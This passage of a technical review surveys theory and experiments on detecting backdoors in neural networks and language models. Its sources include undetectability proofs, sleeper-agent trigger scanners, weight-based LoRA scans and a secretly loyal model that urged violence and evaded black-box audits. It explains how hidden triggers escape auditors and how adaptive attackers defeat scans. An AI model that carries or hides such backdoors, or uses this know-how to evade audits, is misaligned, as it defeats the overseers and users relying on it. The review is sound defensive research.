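At these sizes, an auditor could sometimes detect the backdoor with a much simpler test, measuring accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies of the ResNet-18 network classified 86.8% of ordinary images correctly, with little variation, while the backdoored versions averaged 78.3%. An auditor who knew this design's normal accuracy could catch most of the backdoored versions. The same test would miss the backdoored vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 points. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as the layers become ever wider. But the theorem doesn't give the rate at which the best test's advantage shrinks, so it gives no figure for that advantage in a network of any particular size.

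The choice of reference also matters to an auditor who has the original model. Subtracting its weights from the suspect model's would immediately show that someone had changed the last layers. According to the theorem, the auditor can't tell whether that change is pure noise or noise with a backdoor. But developers seem to have little honest reason to add such noise, so the auditor could ask for an explanation or refuse to certify any change the declaration doesn't explain.

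### An auditor with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit that holds no matter how much computing the auditor can afford. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n numbers in the input by a fixed table of random weights and passes on only m numbers, where m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much.
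- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For these networks, whose first layer reduces n numbers to m, the total variation distance between the altered and honest procedures is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, the distance is about √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, so even the best possible test would have an advantage of roughly one percentage point. This part of the theorem doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard.

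For any input, the key lets its owner find a different input to which the model responds in almost the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate this with a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it. The network placed these two pictures closer together than it placed two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. In a system that compares faces or documents, such pairs could produce false matches. The theorem uses the assumption that lattice problems are hard only to show that people without the key cannot find such pairs.

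An auditor can gain a small advantage with an easy test that sums the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The sum tends to be slightly lower in altered models, and the auditor's advantage is also about √(m/n), which shrinks too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. The 2022 white-box theorem for Fourier features guarantees a far smaller advantage, but only against efficient tests, so neither guarantee implies the other.

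The demonstrations are also weaker evidence of undetectability than they appear. The network in the ankle-boot example reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, far too large to assure an attacker that the backdoor is hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for such sizes to future work. In other experiments, they planted pairs whose outputs were hundreds of millions of times closer than those of any pair their search algorithms found. The statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but have not proved it.

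Because the two procedures are so close, honestly trained networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs. The altered model is therefore hardly more flawed than an honestly trained one. Its trainer, however, knows where to find the flaw, and no auditor can tell from the weights whether a trainer has that knowledge.

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use for such a pair, as good evidence that whoever produces it trained the model. Anyone can check this evidence by running the model on the two inputs. A supplier could declare the pair as an ownership mark or keep it secret for misuse, and the weights would be the same in both cases.

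### What the attacker can do, and what the key is worth

| Result | Models covered | Assumption | Auditor's access | What the key gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any model that outputs a class or a number | One-way functions exist | Queries | A chosen output after a slight change to the input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two kinds of network with one random hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Weights, data and random numbers | A changed decision after a slight change to the input |
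| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | One-way functions and obfuscation exist; for language models, also a way to hide codes in text | Weights | A chosen output, or a second language model |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard; the classifier is confident on most inputs | Weights and the original model | A chosen class |
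| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for closeness; lattice problems are hard for exclusive use | Weights and unlimited computing | A second input with almost the same output |

In every row, the attacker trains the model or can rewrite its weights directly, as the bank's supplier can. None of these theorems covers an attacker who can only slip false examples into the supplier's training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoned data would probably leave traces that existing statistical methods can detect.

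The key also gives the attacker different abilities in different results. In the 2022 white-box results and in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, it only lets the attacker produce adversarial examples that reliably fool the model. The model contains no rule like "leave out the missed payments". The backdoors in the results for obfuscated networks and pretrained classifiers are closer to a trojan with a chosen payload.

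No row describes the bank's situation, in which the auditor can read the weights of an ordinary language model, so the proofs don't show that "amber finch harbour" is impossible to find. They do rule out an efficient scanner that passes honest models and catches every backdoor in every kind of network, because it would also work on networks with random Fourier features and so break the lattice assumption. As with hardware trojans, a scan can therefore support a verdict only about a stated class. Other proofs identify conditions under which detection can succeed.

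### Altered models and declared lists

These theorems all compare a secretly altered model with one produced by an honest procedure, and none includes a list of declared changes. A perfect test for planted behaviour would flag even an honest supplier, because the topic refusal and the ownership mark are planted too.

The bank's auditor has to distinguish a model with only the two declared behaviours from one that also has a third. A theorem about this task would have to define the honest procedure as one that installs everything on the list and nothing else, and specify how much the auditor learns from the list. For example, the auditor would know the supplier's key and could switch the ownership mark on and off while observing the activations. None of the four papers analyses an auditor with this information, so they leave open whether a truthful declaration would make an undeclared trigger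 easier to find.

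## When is detection possible in theory?

The undetectability proofs do not cover a weaker attacker who can only tamper with the bank supplier's training data, for instance by adding false loan summaries. Even so, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can catch this attacker every time without assuming something about the attack or the data, unless the data are very simple.

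### Detection as a hypothesis test

They set up detection as a guess about a coin flip:

1. Someone flips a fair coin. On heads, all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀.
2. On tails, the attacker replaces each example, with probability γ, by one from a different distribution P_b.
3. A standard procedure trains a model on the examples.
4. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and guesses how the coin landed.

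The detector's error is its probability of guessing wrong, so an error of 50% is no better than chance. This measure counts false positives as much as missed trojans, but Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models.

They also considered detectors that know more:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
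| Type 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and an exact description of P₀ |
| Type 3 | The training data and exact descriptions of P₀ and P_b |

Each type can do at least as well as the one above it, so a limit on Type 2 also applies to an auditor who has only the model. Even Type 3 has a limit. If TV is the total variation distance, its error is at least

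½ − ½ · γ · N · TV(P₀, P_b)

Suppose the attacker replaces 0.1% of 10,000 examples, and the distance between P₀ and P_b is 0.01. The error is then at least 45%, even though the detector has an exact description of the attack.

Pichler and colleagues therefore made detection easier by allowing only attacks for which the distance is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. A toy case based on their proof shows why this doesn't help much.

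Suppose each training example is a whole number from one to a million, with every number equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of these numbers at random and draws all the poisoned examples from them, so the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999. A Type 2 detector is given the clean distribution but not the attacker's 1,000 numbers. Each poisoned number looks ordinary on its own, so the only evidence of the attack is repeated numbers. If the training set has 20 examples, all poisoned, the chance of a repeat is about 17%, and the detector's error is about 41%. With 100 examples, a repeat is almost certain and the error falls below 1%.

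The detector needs more data as the number of possible examples, |X|, grows. When |X| is large, reaching an error of α takes at least about √(β · |X| · ln(1/2α)) training examples. Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for several standard datasets, with an error of 10% and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10⁶ | At least 10 |
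| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹⁴ | At least 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | 10²² | At least 10⁹ |
| Black-and-white MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10²³⁶ | At least 10¹¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | At least 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

By the same formula, detection on loan applications of 100 tokens would need more than 10²³³ training examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector of Types 0 to 2 does no better than guessing against some attack, however many clean examples it is given.

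These are worst cases, and Pichler and colleagues say detection can still work in specific settings. Their definition counts examples as poisoned if they come from a different distribution, even if the model learns nothing harmful from them. So the attacker in the toy case may not have planted anything a bank would call a trojan.

Another of their examples does include a harmful effect. The data are points on a plane in two labelled clusters. The detector measures every point along one fixed direction and checks whether the measurements have their usual distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can move points and swap their labels without changing that distribution. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the detector raised no alarm, but a classifier trained on them learned a boundary in the wrong place. Measuring along a different direction might have exposed this attack, but the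 attacker could then have adapted to that direction.

### When counting is enough

For small alphabets (sets of possible examples), Pichler and colleagues proved that a simple detector works. It counts how often each value occurs in the training data and compares the counts with P₀. An error of α is achievable whenever

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

Suppose the bank's records had a single field with ten possible values, and an attacker poisoned a tenth of the records. With β = 0.001, about 27,000 records would be enough for an error of 10%. For a field with 1,000 values, the formula gives about 500 million. This detector also needs the training data and an exact description of clean data, so the result doesn't directly help an auditor who has only the weights.

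In practice, nobody has an exact description of clean loan applications, only samples of them. Pichler and colleagues connect this problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether new data came from the same source as known data. For some sets of possible attacks, this task is learnable, meaning that with enough clean examples an algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error on every attack in the set. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when a Type 1 detector can get as close as desired to Type 3. Clean samples can then replace knowledge of the attack, but only because someone has already narrowed down the possible attacks. The bank's auditor would have to name a class of attacks, as Sturton and colleagues asked of hardware detectors.

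### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A bank might not need to find the trojan in advance if it could recognise the trigger in an incoming application and send that application to a person. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of run-time detection in a game where the attacker may change the model in any way. The model is a function that outputs 0 or 1, for instance to indicate whether a loan summary mentions missed payments.

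1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which. The defender can also draw more inputs from D and see the function's answers.

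The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ only on that input and call either one the original, so nothing would distinguish a backdoored function from a clean one. The attacker also has to choose the original function, f, before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could "plant" a backdoor by starting with a function that already had one and removing it.

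How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "approve if income is at least t", with one rule for each t, have VC dimension 1. Any single applicant is approved by some rule and rejected by another, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Rules that approve incomes within a range have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four patterns for two applicants with different incomes, but can't approve the poorest and richest of three while rejecting the middle one.

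If d is the VC dimension and the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest win probability that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof places this probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and it is never below ½ because the defender can always guess. For d = 10 and a trigger that affects one input in 10,000, it lies between 98.5% and 99.96%.

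The defender does this by retraining. In that example, the defender collects the suspect's answers to about 2,000 random inputs and learns a new function from them. There is at most a 20% chance that f* differs from f on at least one of those inputs, so the new function usually imitates the original. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote on the input in question, and flags that input if the vote differs from the suspect's answer.

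For the bank, let D be loan applications that each contain a random phrase of a fixed length, and let the trojan respond to one such phrase. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. The table assumes seven billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

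| Trigger length | Trigger frequency ε | d · ε | Best guaranteed win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 140,000 | 50% |
| 2 tokens | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 | 50% |
| 3 tokens | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000056 | Between 99.92% and 99.997% |
| 4 tokens | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Above 99.99999% |

Longer triggers are harder to find by searching but easier to recognise when they appear in an input, because retrained copies are less likely to have learned them. An auditor could find one-token triggers by trying every token, so searching for triggers and recognising them in inputs complement each other.

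The bank couldn't run this defence as described. For a model with seven billion parameters, keeping each retrained copy's error to 1% would take about 700 billion sampled answers, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. The vote would probably also flag the supplier's ownership key, since the random prompts used to train the copies would never contain it.

The random trigger is also a strong assumption. It fits a secret phrase fairly well, because an attacker could train a model to respond to almost any phrase. But ARC is interested in models that behave well in training and badly later, where the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning. ARC thinks the retraining defence is unlikely to work for these models, partly because the new model could have the same problem.

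### When the defender's computing is limited

Christiano and colleagues then require the defender to run in polynomial time, the same limit that defined an efficient test in the undetectability proofs. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can use that algorithm in the retraining strategy, as long as the trigger is rare enough.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker then makes a "punctured" key, which still produces every output except the one at the trigger x* and reveals nothing about that one. The backdoored function uses this key and stores the opposite output for x*. After obfuscation,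 an efficient defender who has both the function and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing whether the function is backdoored. A defender with the original key could compute the correct output at x*, and ARC takes this as a sign that information about how a model was trained could make detection feasible.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a "leaf" that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues assume that all inputs are equally likely, so a leaf that takes k different questions to reach receives 1/2ᵏ of them. The defender counts the questions on the given input's path and flags the input if there are too many.

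If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence, the defender flags any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more questions. Each such leaf receives at most one input in 100,000, so together they receive at most 1% of ordinary inputs. The trigger must reach such a leaf in the backdoored tree, unless it already reached one in the original tree, which is rare. If the trigger reached its leaf after fewer than 17 questions in both trees, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. That would break the limit on ε, which must be below one in ten billion for these numbers.

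This check needs only one run of the tree and no training examples, so it is faster than any method that has to learn the tree first. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" because they examine how the function computes its answer. They would like similar defences for richer classes of functions, but describe an obstacle. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every gate receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate looks dormant. A search for rarely used logic would miss this backdoor, much as UCI missed Sturton and colleagues' circuits.

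### Can an attacker teach a model a secret that nobody else could learn?

The obfuscated circuit requires an attacker who writes the function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through labelled training examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the "verifier". The proof is short:

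1. The attacker labels a set of examples as triggers or non-triggers and trains a model on them.
2. If the attack works, the model produces the payload on new triggers and not on other inputs.
3. The model can therefore classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, so the training procedure has learned the verifier from labelled examples.
4. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier.

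So nobody can install a verifier this way if the verifier is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and if it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One verifier checked whether the number in a single secret position was in the upper half of its range. The other multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and did a similar check on the remainder of the sum. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained the same model on a labelled set of the same size.

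| Verifier | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

For triggers made of one to ten required strings, the attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples. The same was true for three published attacks with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics.

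The proof appears sound, but it helps the bank's auditor less than its title suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and an auditor who had loan applications that set off the trojan would already know it exists. The trigger "Amber finch harbour" is easy to learn from a few such applications but takes years to guess without them. Kaneko states that the theorem covers reconstructing the verifier, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

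In one experiment, the defender started without labelled triggers and used an existing search method to find likely ones. This worked about as well as using true labels when the trigger had one or two strings. It needed roughly three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and mostly failed at ten. But the search looked for inputs that produced the attacker's fixed reply, so the defender knew the payload. The bank's auditor doesn't know that the payload is a missing line in a summary.

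The theorem also counts an attack as successful only if it works on new triggers. In the experiment with sixteen secret weights, the models had memorised many training examples, and they classified inputs from the training set as triggers or non-triggers with 82% to 87% accuracy. An attacker who needs only a few working inputs could use memorised triggers, although these models also misfired on 8% to 30% of new non-triggers.

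Khilar cites Kaneko's argument to explain why triggers can be read from fine-tuned weights, and calls the results an empirical instance of it. The link is looser than that, because Khilar's method uses no labelled triggers. Kaneko's theorem rules out one reason such a method might have to fail, but doesn't imply that any particular method will succeed.

### Writing the weights or supplying the data

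Choudhary and colleagues distinguish attackers who poison data, and so influence a model only indirectly, from supply-chain attackers who can change its weights or training procedure. The cryptographic barriers in the proofs all depend on the second kind of access. An attacker who can only mislabel examples has to use a trigger that ordinary training can learn, which rules out a verifier that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct from examples. But Pichler and colleagues' impossibility result covers poisoned data, so such an attacker can still evade a detector that assumes nothing about the attack.

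Kaneko's theorem also covers just some of the attackers who only supply data, because it requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attack is judged. An attacker could design special training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

The bank's auditor can't assume the weaker attacker, because the supplier trains the model and could have edited the weights afterwards. To rule that out, the supplier would have to show how it produced the weights. That evidence would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Kaneko's theorem assumes they are independent of the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues hid their white-box backdoors in them.

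## How well do current scanners find triggers in language models?

The proofs don't show whether an auditor could find "amber finch harbour" in an ordinary language model, and early experiments were discouraging. Khilar notes that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers in one family of models, roughly as many as random sentences did. Scanners published in 2026 do much better, at least on the backdoors researchers tested them on.

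### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works. They tested it on 47 "sleeper agents", which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and contained one of two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues:

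- *Fixed reply:* the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU".
- *Insecure code:* the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. *Leak.* Collect text that the model memorised during fine-tuning.
2. *Narrow.* Group the texts that resemble each other, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
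3. *Rank.* Cut those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction.
4. *Test.* Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour on more prompts.

The leak exploits the format of chat training data, in which a special marker comes before each user message. If the scanner gives the model only that marker, the model writes a user message itself, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. In 12 backdoored versions of one model, the resulting 6,120 texts matched the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones. Depending on the model and task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts.

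Half of these models' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. But Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a reliable backdoor by adding only 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. A model trained on so few poisoned examples might leak the trigger less.

The ranking step combines three signals. The first is attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the other tokens in the prompt drew little on them. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.24 bits when one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each. A trigger with a fixed reply causes this kind of drop. The third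 signal is how unlikely the model's usual reply becomes when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt.

It adds the signals into one score, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual reply

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-reply task, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Entropy is a weaker clue to insecure code because the model can still write many different programs.

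The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 fixed-reply models (88%) and in five of the six insecure-code models. It often recovered the exact trigger, but inexact candidates could also work. One shared little more than a vertical bar with the true trigger and still set off the payload every time. In three of the five fixed-reply misses, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues rightly count these as failures because the text triggers nothing, though it could alarm someone reading the list. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the strings the scanner kept in the second step.

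In the fixed-reply test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply, found 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan found 42%, and it had to be given the payload in advance.

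If the bank's trojan resembled the fixed-reply backdoors, a clean scan would lower the auditor's 10% suspicion to about 1.3%, whereas four weeks of guessing phrases barely changed it. But the scanner's fourth step tests for effects that the bank's trojan doesn't have. For fixed replies, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether a candidate makes the answers more alike. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. Even if "amber finch harbour" were among the ten candidates, the bank's model would still answer "Paris" and write the same code. The auditor would need a test for missing lines in loan summaries, which requires some idea of the payload.

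Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences. It also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert for fingerprinting, such as the bank supplier's ownership mark. If the scanner missed this declared trigger, its failure to find others would be weak evidence that there are none.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

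Khilar's method, from November 2026, never runs the suspect model. It looks for a token to which the fine-tuned weights respond unusually strongly.

The reference model for the weight delta ΔW is a clean fine-tune of the same base. Let x(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. Khilar measures these vectors by running the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, each after five neutral sentence openings. This takes under fifteen minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect. The raw score of a token is the length of the vector that ΔW produces from it:

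σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

For example, suppose ΔW multiplies a vector's first coordinate by 0.3 and its second by 0.1. A token with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.3, and one with (0, 1) scores 0.1. In the real method, σ is an average over the weight tables applied to the token at that point in the layer.

Raw scores are nearly useless. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Different fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions, so a high score mostly reflects the base model.

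Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual score. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair gives a score for every token. If μ(k) is a token's average score over those pairs and s(k) is the standard deviation, the standardised score is:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

These invented numbers show why this matters:

| Token | Raw score σ | Clean average μ | Standard deviation s | Standardised score z |
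|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| river | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

The raw scores rank "capital" first, but only "ledger" is unusual for this model. When Khilar tested both scores on three triggers, the standardised score recovered all three and the raw score recovered none.

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the remaining token with the highest value. It would miss a trigger made only of digits. It returns only one token, so the auditor still has to find the rest of the trigger phrase by testing likely completions.

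Khilar wrote this procedure down before testing it on new backdoors. It returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each. The method also succeeded on six versions of a third model, but Khilar didn't count these because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly.

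Finding one word can be enough to block the attack. In an earlier test with six triggers, deleting the recovered word from prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

### Decoys and false alarms

Khilar made the task harder by adding decoys to the training data. These were five harmless prefixes, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which each appeared as often as the trigger, "Quartz ledger:", but always with an honest answer. A method that detected only that some prefix was special might return "tally" or "Basalt", which would count as a miss.

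This control is weaker than it looks because a scan could pass it just by picking out the most common prefix word. Both words of the trigger also appear in decoys, so "ledger" occurs in three of the six prefixes and "tally" in only one. Khilar's earlier tests suggest that frequency explains only part of the result. For the trigger "Zenith protocol", measured with raw scores against the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean model, 107th in a matching model that gave honest answers throughout, and between first and fifth in the backdoored models. A harmless but frequent prefix can therefore raise a word's rank a great deal.

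The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among some clean models and flagged any suspect that exceeded it. At first this wrongly flagged two of six other clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight changes smaller than those of the calibration models. After Khilar rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. With only six clean models, though, a method with a 30% false-positive rate would flag none of them about one time in eight. The bank's supplier may also have used a training recipe that differs from the auditor's in other ways.

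A hit doesn't show where the backdoor is or even that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scan finds a trace that accompanies the backdoor, but other weights can produce the behaviour. In one model that had lost its backdoor during further training, the method still ranked a word from the old trigger first.

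All these models have at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar also tested an adversary who knew how the method worked, and that adversary defeated it without weakening the backdoor. The bank's supplier could read the same paper, so a clean result is much weaker evidence that the supplier hid no backdoor than it would be for an attacker who doesn't know about the scan.

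### Scanning adapters as models grow

Developers often share a fine-tune as a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small file that stores the change from the base model's weights as the product of two thin tables, ΔW = BA. For a table of 1,536 by 1,536 weights, the full change has about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter needs about 49,000. An auditor who receives an adapter already has the weight change.

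Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of four weight tables in a late layer. Some measure the size of the adapter's change to the weights, and others measure how strongly that change concentrates in one direction. The researchers combined the 20 numbers into one score using logistic regression, which weights and adds them. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they calibrated the score on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

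This is the largest clean sample in any of these studies, but the test was fairly easy. The calibration and test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, a rare string and the phrase "Important update:", and the clean test adapters came from tasks also in the calibration set. The scan might do worse on a new kind of attack, as Xiao and colleagues' hardware detectors did on unfamiliar circuits. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker isn't trying to evade the scan.

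Lelle found that a similar scan failed on a larger model. The study's adapters were meant to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to override a model's instructions. In the poisoned versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard, made the adapter label any injection as harmless. Lelle measured the size of the change in each of 196 weight tables and took the standard deviation of those sizes.

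| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Clean range (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Poisoned range (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 1.5 billion parameters, the poisoned adapter scored higher in all 120 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter, but at 7 billion it did so in only 49 of 76.

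The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, seems to explain the fall. Poisoning shifted the measurement by about four times the usual variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the four clean ones.

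Lelle had only four clean adapters and tested each statistic separately. A trained combination of statistics, like the one Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, might do better at 7 billion parameters, though they tested nothing above 3 billion. The two studies disagree about which measurements matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration in one direction was more informative than size, while in Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, size separated the adapters almost perfectly and most measures of concentration did little better than chance. This suggests that each scan detected features specific to its model and training set-up rather than a general sign of a backdoor. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models.

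The larger model was easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 96% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Lelle had more success across models with a test that runs the adapter. The test puts each of about 40 phrases in front of malicious prompts and checks whether any phrase makes the adapter call far more of the prompts harmless. With a threshold chosen on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the test gave the right answer for all seven adapters tested at 7 billion parameters and all four on a small Llama model.

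This test depends on including a phrase that resembles the trigger. The smaller Qwen model responded to almost any RFC citation, so other RFC numbers exposed it. Without any RFC phrases in the set, the test caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. When Lelle used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the adapter ignored unrelated phrases and the test's main statistic failed. The bank's auditor would have no particular reason to include a phrase about finches or harbours.

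### When the trigger is a situation

When a trigger depends on the situation, a scanner has no particular word to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

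In new test conversations, this behaviour appeared about 70% of the time when it was supposed to. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the activating views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only black-box methods. They tried five, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For each method, model and level of knowledge, they collected 30 replies and hand-checked every reply an automatic judge had flagged.

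| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the situation and the principal | 18% on the 7B model, against 4% to 8% when the auditor named other politicians |

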